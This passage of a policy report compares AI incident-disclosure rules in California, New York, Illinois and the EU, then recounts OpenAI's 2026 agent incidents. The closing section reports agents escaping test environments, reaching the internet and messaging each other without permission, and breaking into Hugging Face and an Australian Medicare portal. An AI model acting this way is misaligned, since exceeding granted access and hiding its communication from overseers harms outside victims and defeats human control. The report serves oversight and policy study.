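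The delay for unapproved drugs is a worse precedent. It applies to a minority of trials, but developers first test nearly every frontier model before release, so in AI the delay would apply to nearly all first tests. A lab could also keep a model for internal use and never release it. Two years is too long as well, because the lab may have replaced the model several times by then. A deadline of 90 days after the test or the day of release, whichever comes first, would protect a launch without hiding the results for the model's whole useful life.

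Danger is a better reason than competition for keeping results secret. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a post on an AI safety forum, warns that registration shouldn't force researchers to publish hazardous results, and that failing to publish after registering may also reveal too much. If a lab posted reassuring scores within a week and withheld alarming ones, hackers could infer from a missing score that the model was worth stealing. The public timetable should therefore be the same whatever the score, and the lab should send the full result to the government immediately. The public entry could name the type of threat and the threshold but leave out the test questions, since questions about biological weapons might be dangerous to publish. Officials would still sometimes need the power to postpone an alarming result, and they would have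 to postpone some harmless ones too so that a delay revealed nothing.

The other common objection is that AI tests change too quickly for anyone to fix them in advance. A test that was hard when a lab designed it may indeed be easy by the time the model is ready. But a plan only has to be registered before the results exist, so a lab could redesign its test, register the new version the next day and run it the day after. ClinicalTrials.gov lets sponsors update their entries and keeps the earlier versions, so readers can see what changed and when. Labs could still explore with unregistered tests, but they couldn't cite a reassuring score from one as evidence that a model was below its threshold.

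## California's frontier AI law, and those of New York and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, three months after receiving the report on frontier AI policy he had requested. SB 53 was the first state AI safety law in the country and took effect on January 1, 2026, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 follows the approach that Bommasani and colleagues called "trust but verify". Labs write their own safety rules but must publish them, follow them and report certain information to the state.

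### Who and what the law covers

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Operations used for later improvements count towards the total, so a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and refined with another 3 × 10²⁵ is over the threshold, at 1.1 × 10²⁶. Most of the duties apply to "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

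Smaller frontier developers must also report serious incidents, but the section on penalties applies only to large developers. A startup with a powerful model and few customers would break the law by hiding an incident but would face no civil penalty under it.

Nearly all the duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must have done at least one of these things:

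- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or done something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

Information that people can easily find elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price, however large, is not property damage. Securities law, by contrast, covers shareholders' losses but not other people's.

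The words "single incident" exclude a lot. If criminals used a model to steal $100,000 from each of 20,000 people, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might well treat each theft as a separate incident.

### What labs must publish

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, when it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles the risks of using models internally. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

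The law lets each lab set its own thresholds. Its main contribution is that a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. The risk of a fine also gives labs a reason to promise less, since it would be hard to fine a company for breaking a commitment that it only "aims to" keep, the kind of wording Google DeepMind has used.

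When a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The duty applies only when the developer makes the model available to third parties other than evaluators testing it, so the developer doesn't have to report publicly on a model used only inside the lab.

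Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require them to show that full text to the state.

California's law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A misleading system card could therefore break the law even if the lab has no outside investors.

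### Summaries of internal use

The only routine report on models used inside the lab goes to California's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses and gives the office in writing. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the public cannot obtain them through a records request.

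The law doesn't list what a summary must contain or prescribe any tests, although a lab has to follow whatever its framework promises about assessing internal use. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, notes in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that companies must file even when nothing has changed, and worries that routine paperwork could bury the few useful findings.

### Critical safety incidents

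A developer must report four kinds of event, which the law calls critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

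The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can file reports too, but the office only has to review those from developers.

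The office or the state's attorney general may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering the risks to security and trade secrets. The law has no procedure for warning other labs or the owner of a system that a model has attacked.

From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. No count of incident reports appears to be public yet. The yearly reports may reveal little, because so few companies train models this large that any detail could identify the one involved.

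A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each failure to report an incident, and the same maximum applies to violations of most of the law's other rules. Only the attorney general can sue to collect these fines. The daily fines that the FDA can impose on drug trial sponsors would exceed $1 million in under three months, though the agency never seems to impose them.

### What escapes the law

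Suppose that on March 3 a lab finds that its new internal model can write working attacks on most common operating systems. Nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived anyone, so there is no critical safety incident. The lab isn't releasing the model, so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report. It sent its last quarterly summary on March 1, and the next is due June 1. The state may know nothing for about 90 days, and will then learn only what the company decides to put in the summary. By contrast, a drug company has 15 days to report an alarming animal test.

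If a foreign intelligence service copied that model's weights, SB 53 also would not require the lab to report the theft until it caused a death, an injury or a catastrophe.

The law did not cover an attack that happened in its first year. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said that the breach did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That answer is unsurprising given the law's text. Nobody was reported hurt, the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, and the only other possible category, deception, concerns a model that deceives its own developer. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. California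 sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

The deception category already covers events in which nobody is hurt, so the legislature accepted that some near misses should be reported. It could easily have closed some of these gaps by also requiring reports of stolen weights and escaped agents even when nobody is hurt.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can report some of what the company does not. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Contracts that forbid such disclosures are illegal. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must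 also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably excludes an engineer who works on training and happens to see alarming test results. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the definition. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but hiding a dangerous capability often isn't a violation. The engineer therefore has the least protection when reporting a hidden capability, which is also when the state has the fewest other ways to find out.

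### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. She had complained that the bill's duties were broad and not specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed in July. The table compares SB 53 with the amended New York text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and the Illinois law (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

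| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| What starts the clock | Discovering an incident | Determining that one has occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief | Having facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Time to report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
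| Who sets the schedule for internal-use summaries, if not quarterly | The company | The company, if the office agrees | The company, if the agency agrees |
| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| First yearly report | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

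The states' reporting deadlines differ more than they appear to. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) points out that California requires a report only when an incident has definitely happened. If a lab found good evidence on a Monday that a model had escaped its controls and injured someone, and confirmed it ten days later, New York and Illinois would require the report by that Thursday. On Route Fifty's reading, California would not require it until 25 days after that Monday. Starting the clock at a reasonable belief, as New York and Illinois do, also removes the incentive to investigate slowly, an incentive that the SEC's cybersecurity rule leaves in place.

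But all three states define the same four kinds of incident in almost the same words. New York and Illinois will hear sooner than California about the same narrow set of events, and the Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have been reportable under any of the three laws. New York can fix this most easily, because its new office may consider adding reporting requirements by regulation, such as what a company must submit after an incident. California and Illinois would need new legislation to add a kind of incident.

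Both newer laws also require large developers to register with the state, name their main owners and pay a share of the cost of oversight. Registration gives officials a list of the developers they should expect reports from, which SB 53 does not provide.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the lab, and the lab cannot tie the auditor's fee to the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, examines internal controls and reports any material departures from the rules. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

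The audit has two weaknesses as a check on disclosure. First, it covers the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but not the separate section that requires labs to report incidents. An auditor might notice an unreported incident while checking whether the lab followed its framework, but the law doesn't require the auditor to look for one. Second, state officials receive only the redacted report, so the auditor will know more about the lab than the government does.

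Levi and colleagues see the three laws as part of an emerging patchwork, while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls them essentially a national framework. Crowell & Moring's description is more accurate for incident reports. All three laws set a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger, and a lab that sends the same report to all three states within 72 hours would meet every other incident-reporting deadline.

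### Whether to stay narrow

Reason supports SB 53 because it requires disclosure without requiring a regulator's approval before release. There is not yet an agreed way to measure dangerous behaviour in AI, so rigid technical rules could be wrong, and the required reports should supply the evidence for better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the conservative American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three laws, likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

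Reason's main criticism is that the fixed computing threshold will become outdated, as Barnett's figures also suggest. Reason gives the slower estimate, that training efficiency often doubles every 16 months, but even at that rate a lab could, after four years, match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth of the computing power, and fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

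The argument for gathering evidence first works only if the state gets the evidence. If a law doesn't require a report when AI agents break into another company, the state has little to learn from. This is a good reason to widen the list of reportable incidents. Doing so doesn't conflict with Reason's objection to approvals and technical mandates, because it would only expand reporting.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It lists deciding which incident reports need attention first among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. It recommends that California ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, strengthen the organisations that test and assess models, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Its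 contributors have since taken jobs at the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI, so people on several sides of the law know the argument well.

Triaging incident reports is easy while California's law covers so few events, but it becomes hard if the state adds near misses, as GovAI recommends. The state could sort reports by severity and novelty, as the FDA does with drug reactions. Developers might have to report within three days if an agent enters a stranger's server, while a blocked attempt could wait for the quarterly summary.

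The text of SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to verify what a lab reports by inspecting its logs or testing its models, so for now the office mostly has to take the lab's word.

That may change. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety regulations, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, reported. He also signed two bills that year, one to set up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems and one to create a state registry of AI auditors. In November his office published *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), announcing recommendations that go well beyond disclosure:

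- The state would set baseline safety standards, in place of each company writing its own.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and cap the use of AI to build its own successors.

These are proposals, and the announcement doesn't specify which incidents companies would have to report. The proposed testing during training would do the most to close the gap described above, because an outside tester would learn what an internal model can do at about the same time as the lab.

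### The constitutional objections

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. California had required large social media companies to report regularly on how they defined and moderated subjects such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on contested subjects. California later agreed in a settlement not to enforce them.

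A lab could make a similar argument against SB 53. Experts disagree sharply about whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all, but the law requires a company to publish how it assesses and reduces that risk, which means writing as if the danger were real even if the company thinks it is exaggerated.

One reply is that courts give governments more room to require factual, uncontroversial information about what a business sells. SB 53 requires a lab to say what it does to its own product, and it defines the harm by the number of deaths or the dollar value of the damage, which leaves less to opinion than a definition of hate speech. The state could also argue that preventing mass deaths is an unusually strong reason for requiring disclosure. A weaker reply is that labs already publish such frameworks voluntarily, as the legislature noted, because a person who speaks freely can still object to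 an order to speak.

These replies work better for some documents than for others. An incident report records a dated event, so requiring one is easy to defend. A test result, such as 17 working attacks on 50 programs, is also a fact. A framework that explains why the remaining risk is acceptable comes closer to the opinions in *X Corp.* Keeping a document confidential removes some of the objection to publication, but the company still has to write it. A state that wants its rules to survive in court therefore has a reason to ask for results and events before it asks for judgements.

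*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), written on behalf of the venture capital firm a16z, raises a separate objection. Courts read the Constitution as barring states from burdening national commerce excessively, and the paper argues that proposals in California and New York risked doing so by imposing costs elsewhere that far outweigh local benefits. The final laws are easier to defend than this argument suggests. Many of the leading labs are based in California, New York's law covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, and one report can largely serve all three states. In 2023 the Supreme Court also rejected a similar challenge by pork producers to California's rules on how farmers in other states kept pigs.

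### Federal preemption

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws, and the Trump administration wants it to. Supporters argue that 50 sets of rules would slow companies down, especially small ones. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, Thierer told Congress that Sacramento and Albany "should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation". SB 53 partly addresses these concerns by exempting companies that train only smaller models, though it lets one state set rules that most of the industry must follow.

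Two attempts in Congress to preempt state AI laws had failed by April 2026 (Hayden, *Patchwork or Consensus?*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and Government Technology reported that states that don't comply risk losing federal broadband money. A week later Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act anyway (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" federal standard that would replace state rules. California's SB 53 remains in force because an executive order cannot repeal a state law and Congress has not passed the standard.

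Preemption would matter less if the federal standard were at least as strong as the state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts following the same model. Congress could at least require such frameworks without reopening the debate.

The three laws already allow companies to follow a federal standard instead. California may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are equivalent or stricter. A company can then declare that it will follow the federal version, and it violates state law if it doesn't. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore bind a company that chose it. But the designated rule doesn't have to include reports to California, so the state could stop receiving them. Illinois would accept only a federal standard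 that also requires independent audits. New York would require the company to send the state's office a copy of each federal incident report when it files the report.

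## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The three US state laws require labs to report when they release a model, when something goes badly wrong, or when a periodic summary is due. The EU's AI Act, which applies in all 27 member countries, also requires a much earlier report. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of learning that it will use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, so the notice can arrive before anyone knows what the model can do.

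### Notification by computing power

The act reserves its strictest duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category that includes models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the act, places a model in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless its provider (the company that develops the model and puts it on the market) can show that it doesn't belong there.

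The European Commission's *Recital 111*, in the preamble, gives the legislators' reasons. They were worried about what models can do, but thought the full range of a model's abilities might become clear only after its release. Computing power was one reasonable approximation. Companies also know in advance how much they will use, because they have to set aside the chips before training starts. Suppose a lab approves a plan on January 10 for a training run that will use 4 × 10²⁵ operations and finish in June. It has to notify the Commission by January 24, about five months before it has a finished model to test. But the notice only has to show that the model will cross the threshold, so the Commission learns little except that a large model is coming.

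When it notifies, a provider can contest the classification under the European Commission's *Article 52* by arguing that its model, "exceptionally", does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. For example, a company might show that its model scores far below the current leaders. The provider bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the strict duties apply.

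A fixed threshold may include too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code on safety and security warned of this in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. They had written the code for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Most of those would be far from the frontier, and each provider would have to argue its own case. A fixed threshold may also miss a very capable model that a lab trained efficiently, which was Barnett's objection to compute thresholds in general.

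The EU can correct both errors more easily than California, because the Commission can change the threshold or add capability benchmarks without new legislation. The Commission can also place a smaller model in the category, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, based on factors such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026.

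### The framework and the model report

The act is brief about what providers of these models must do. The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires two main documents.

The framework explains how a company assesses risks and which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. It resembles the framework that California requires, but the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far, and explain its reasoning. Of the rules discussed so far, this requirement comes closest to providing advance warning of a dangerous capability.

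The lab in the example gave notice on January 24, so it would need to approve its framework by February 21, four weeks later, and at least two weeks before release. It would then have five business days to give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The model report covers a single model, or several closely related ones. Among other things, it must contain:

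- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test
- any reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using one
- the known limitations of the safeguards
- a general account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

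The company must also describe how it drew out the model's abilities in each test. Together with the samples, this would help officials notice weak elicitation, which trial-style registration could not solve by itself. If five transcripts show a model giving up because it lacked an obvious tool, the AI Office can ask for more transcripts.

The report must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The account of the next six months must also cover the use of other AI models in that work. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, the code does not specify what information to give about internal use. A company might comply by stating that researchers use the model to write code, without saying whether the model works alone for days or whether anyone checks its changes.

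The report needs no approval from the AI Office and is due only by the time the model goes on sale. If the office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The interim version must give the company's reasons for releasing the model but can leave out the detailed test results, so customers could be using the model for three weeks before officials see them.

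After that, a company must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must also update the report if something materially undermines its case for safety, such as a near miss, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or a better testing method. A company that learns its safeguards are weaker than it thought would therefore have to tell the AI Office, but only "within a reasonable amount of time".

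### Deadlines for serious incidents

The code sets four deadlines for a first report, depending on the harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
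| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The time to report runs from when the company knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, with a root cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. As with drug reports, filing an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

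The code gives labs twice as long to report a death as a hacking attack, which seems odd. One possible reason is that an attack may still be spreading, so officials can do more with early news of it. But the first death from an engineered pathogen would also be urgent, and the code has no equivalent of California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger, only a general duty to report "without undue delay".

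The list of harms is much broader than California's. A lab whose model weights were stolen would have five days to report the theft, even if nobody was hurt. A dangerous ability found in testing still does not count as an incident, and a near miss has no deadline of its own.

### Who signed

Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the act. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the leading Chinese developers were not on the list.

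Companies that don't sign the code still have to obey the act, which requires them to report serious incidents without undue delay. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they also have to explain to the AI Office how they intend to comply. But they have not accepted the code's deadlines, so the Commission would have to argue case by case that a report from Meta, for example, came too late.

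### Enforcement since August 2026

The notification duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until its enforcement powers started on August 2, 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a lab with €20 billion in revenue, 3% would be €600 million, while California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

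The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed break-ins by their agents. On September 11 a Commission spokesman told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

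OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent more questions in November, including how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By December 6 it was assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

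If officials were still asking in November how many incidents there had been, the labs' reports had evidently not given them a complete picture. So officials' power to demand answers has mattered as much as the labs' duty to report.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 package of amendments to the act, changed little of this. It is best known for delaying the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring. The Commission's edition of the act, which marks amended passages, shows no changes to the articles on the computing threshold and notification.

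### Models that are not yet on sale

OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act of the July attack on Hugging Face, Euractiv reported. The attack was not reportable in California. It is unclear whether the AI Act covers what a model does during testing. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers cited by Constantin think this means the act does not cover testing.

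That reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the system. The act requires companies to notify the Commission as soon as they know a model will cross the threshold, and the guidelines confirm that this can happen during training. The code also covers risks during development. It would be strange if a company had to notify the Commission about a model in training but did not have to report an attack the model carried out before its release.

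The lawyers' argument is stronger for a model the lab never intends to sell. A lab could claim that such a model is a research tool and never becomes subject to the act, however much the company uses it internally. The exemption does not protect the lab if the model was already on sale when it caused the harm. Courts may have to settle the cases in between, and until they do, a lab has a legal reason to keep its most capable model in-house.

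### What the AI Office sees and the public does not

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| That a model passes the threshold | Within two weeks | A list published by the Commission, without trade secrets |
| Framework | Unredacted | A summary, if needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Model report | Unredacted, by release or up to 15 business days later | A summary, on the same condition |
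| Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days | Nothing required by the code |
| Details of the model's architecture | On request | Nothing required by the code |

Companies may remove commercially sensitive details from the summaries, along with anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary if a model is no riskier than one they have already shown to be safe. In California, by contrast, the state doesn't automatically see more of a lab's framework and release reports than the public does.

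Charnock and colleagues want the public to learn more, at least about internal models. A defender of the EU's design could reply that labs would never publish random transcripts or forecasts of their own dangerous models, and would write more guardedly if they had to. That justifies keeping the full reports private, but not keeping incidents secret. Publishing the date of an attack, the company responsible and the kind of victim would help hackers very little. The public now depends on journalists and spokespeople, and according to Cornelißen, the Commission would not even comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

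Because of confidentiality, the AI Office also needs to be able to check what it receives. In an open letter described by Uuk, three policy groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others objected that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. In 2025 the drafters asked for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and warned that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. Since then the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a whistleblower channel that the drafters had also requested.

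Other critics think the code asks for too much. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said when the company refused to sign that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. The drafters did try to limit the paperwork by letting small companies give less detail and letting reports refer to documents the AI Office already has. Most frontier labs also run these tests for their system cards. The complaint will be stronger if hundreds of ordinary models come under the same rules, which is a good argument for raising the threshold.

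Leaks are a more serious worry. Charnock and colleagues describe developers' concerns that disclosures could reveal a training run to competitors, or help attackers and misaligned models get around safeguards. The researchers propose letting regulators see sensitive details first and publishing some of them after a short delay. That protects against hostile readers of the published disclosures, but not against someone breaking into the regulator's files. The AI Office will hold descriptions of the weak points in most leading labs' safeguards, which makes it an attractive target.

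Labs submit their documents through an encrypted EU system, and the act requires officials to keep them confidential. But the code's security standards apply only to the labs, which must protect their models against attackers including a team of about ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The office that stores the labs' reports should meet at least the same standard.

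The AI Office may also not receive complete model reports, because companies can redact them if their own country's national security laws require it. If the US government classified a lab's findings about biological weapons, for example, European officials would get a report with those findings blacked out.

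## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026 and the federal response

In 2026 OpenAI's agents repeatedly broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' computers. OpenAI told one victim on the day it realised what had happened, and another nearly three months after the break-in. US law does not appear to have required OpenAI to notify either of them.

### Who learned what, and when

Most of the dates before September come from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

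| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training reach the internet and leave each other messages, both without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| June 18 | An agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | Nobody in the Australian government |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert during a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
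| July 5 | A second alert leads staff to take an internal service offline | OpenAI's security responders |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not whose model it was |
| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
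| September 10 | OpenAI tells Services Australia, which runs Medicare | The Australian government |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reveals the Medicare breach | The public |
| October 16 | OpenAI's published cases reach 19 | The public |

The leaders who handled the July 5 alert didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, although another team had seen signs of it in May. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the break-ins.

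OpenAI was much quicker to disclose a flaw that the agents had found in a supplier's software. It told the supplier on July 6, a day after the second alert. Software companies have had a routine for reporting flaws to each other for decades, but there was no routine for telling outsiders that an agent had escaped.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face announced the attack, it said an AI agent was responsible but it did not know which model the agent used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the attack to one of its models on July 20, after an alert about its own systems led the two companies to compare evidence.

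In the first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models involved included "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it added that this was a research prototype it had never intended to release. By then outsiders were asking for more information. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, said OpenAI should share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its statement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published its full report five weeks after its first statement.

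The Australian government waited much longer to be notified. OpenAI told Services Australia about the access to its Medicare portal 84 days after it happened, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). The agent had opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime Minister Albanese complained about the delay to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the agent may have affected three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI had said on July 28 that it was finding other services its models had accessed and would notify the owners directly, but it did not notify Services Australia until 44 days later. The government then took another two weeks to tell the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's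 Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra as well.

According to Fortune's October report *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, most of the 19 cases that OpenAI had published by October 16 dated from May or June. The typical case was therefore three to five months old by then.

### Which duties applied

The SEC's four-day disclosure rule did not apply to OpenAI, which is still a private company. If Hugging Face had been publicly traded and had judged the attack to be material on July 13, it would have had to disclose it by July 17. It voluntarily announced the attack on July 16. Neither that announcement nor a securities filing could have named OpenAI.

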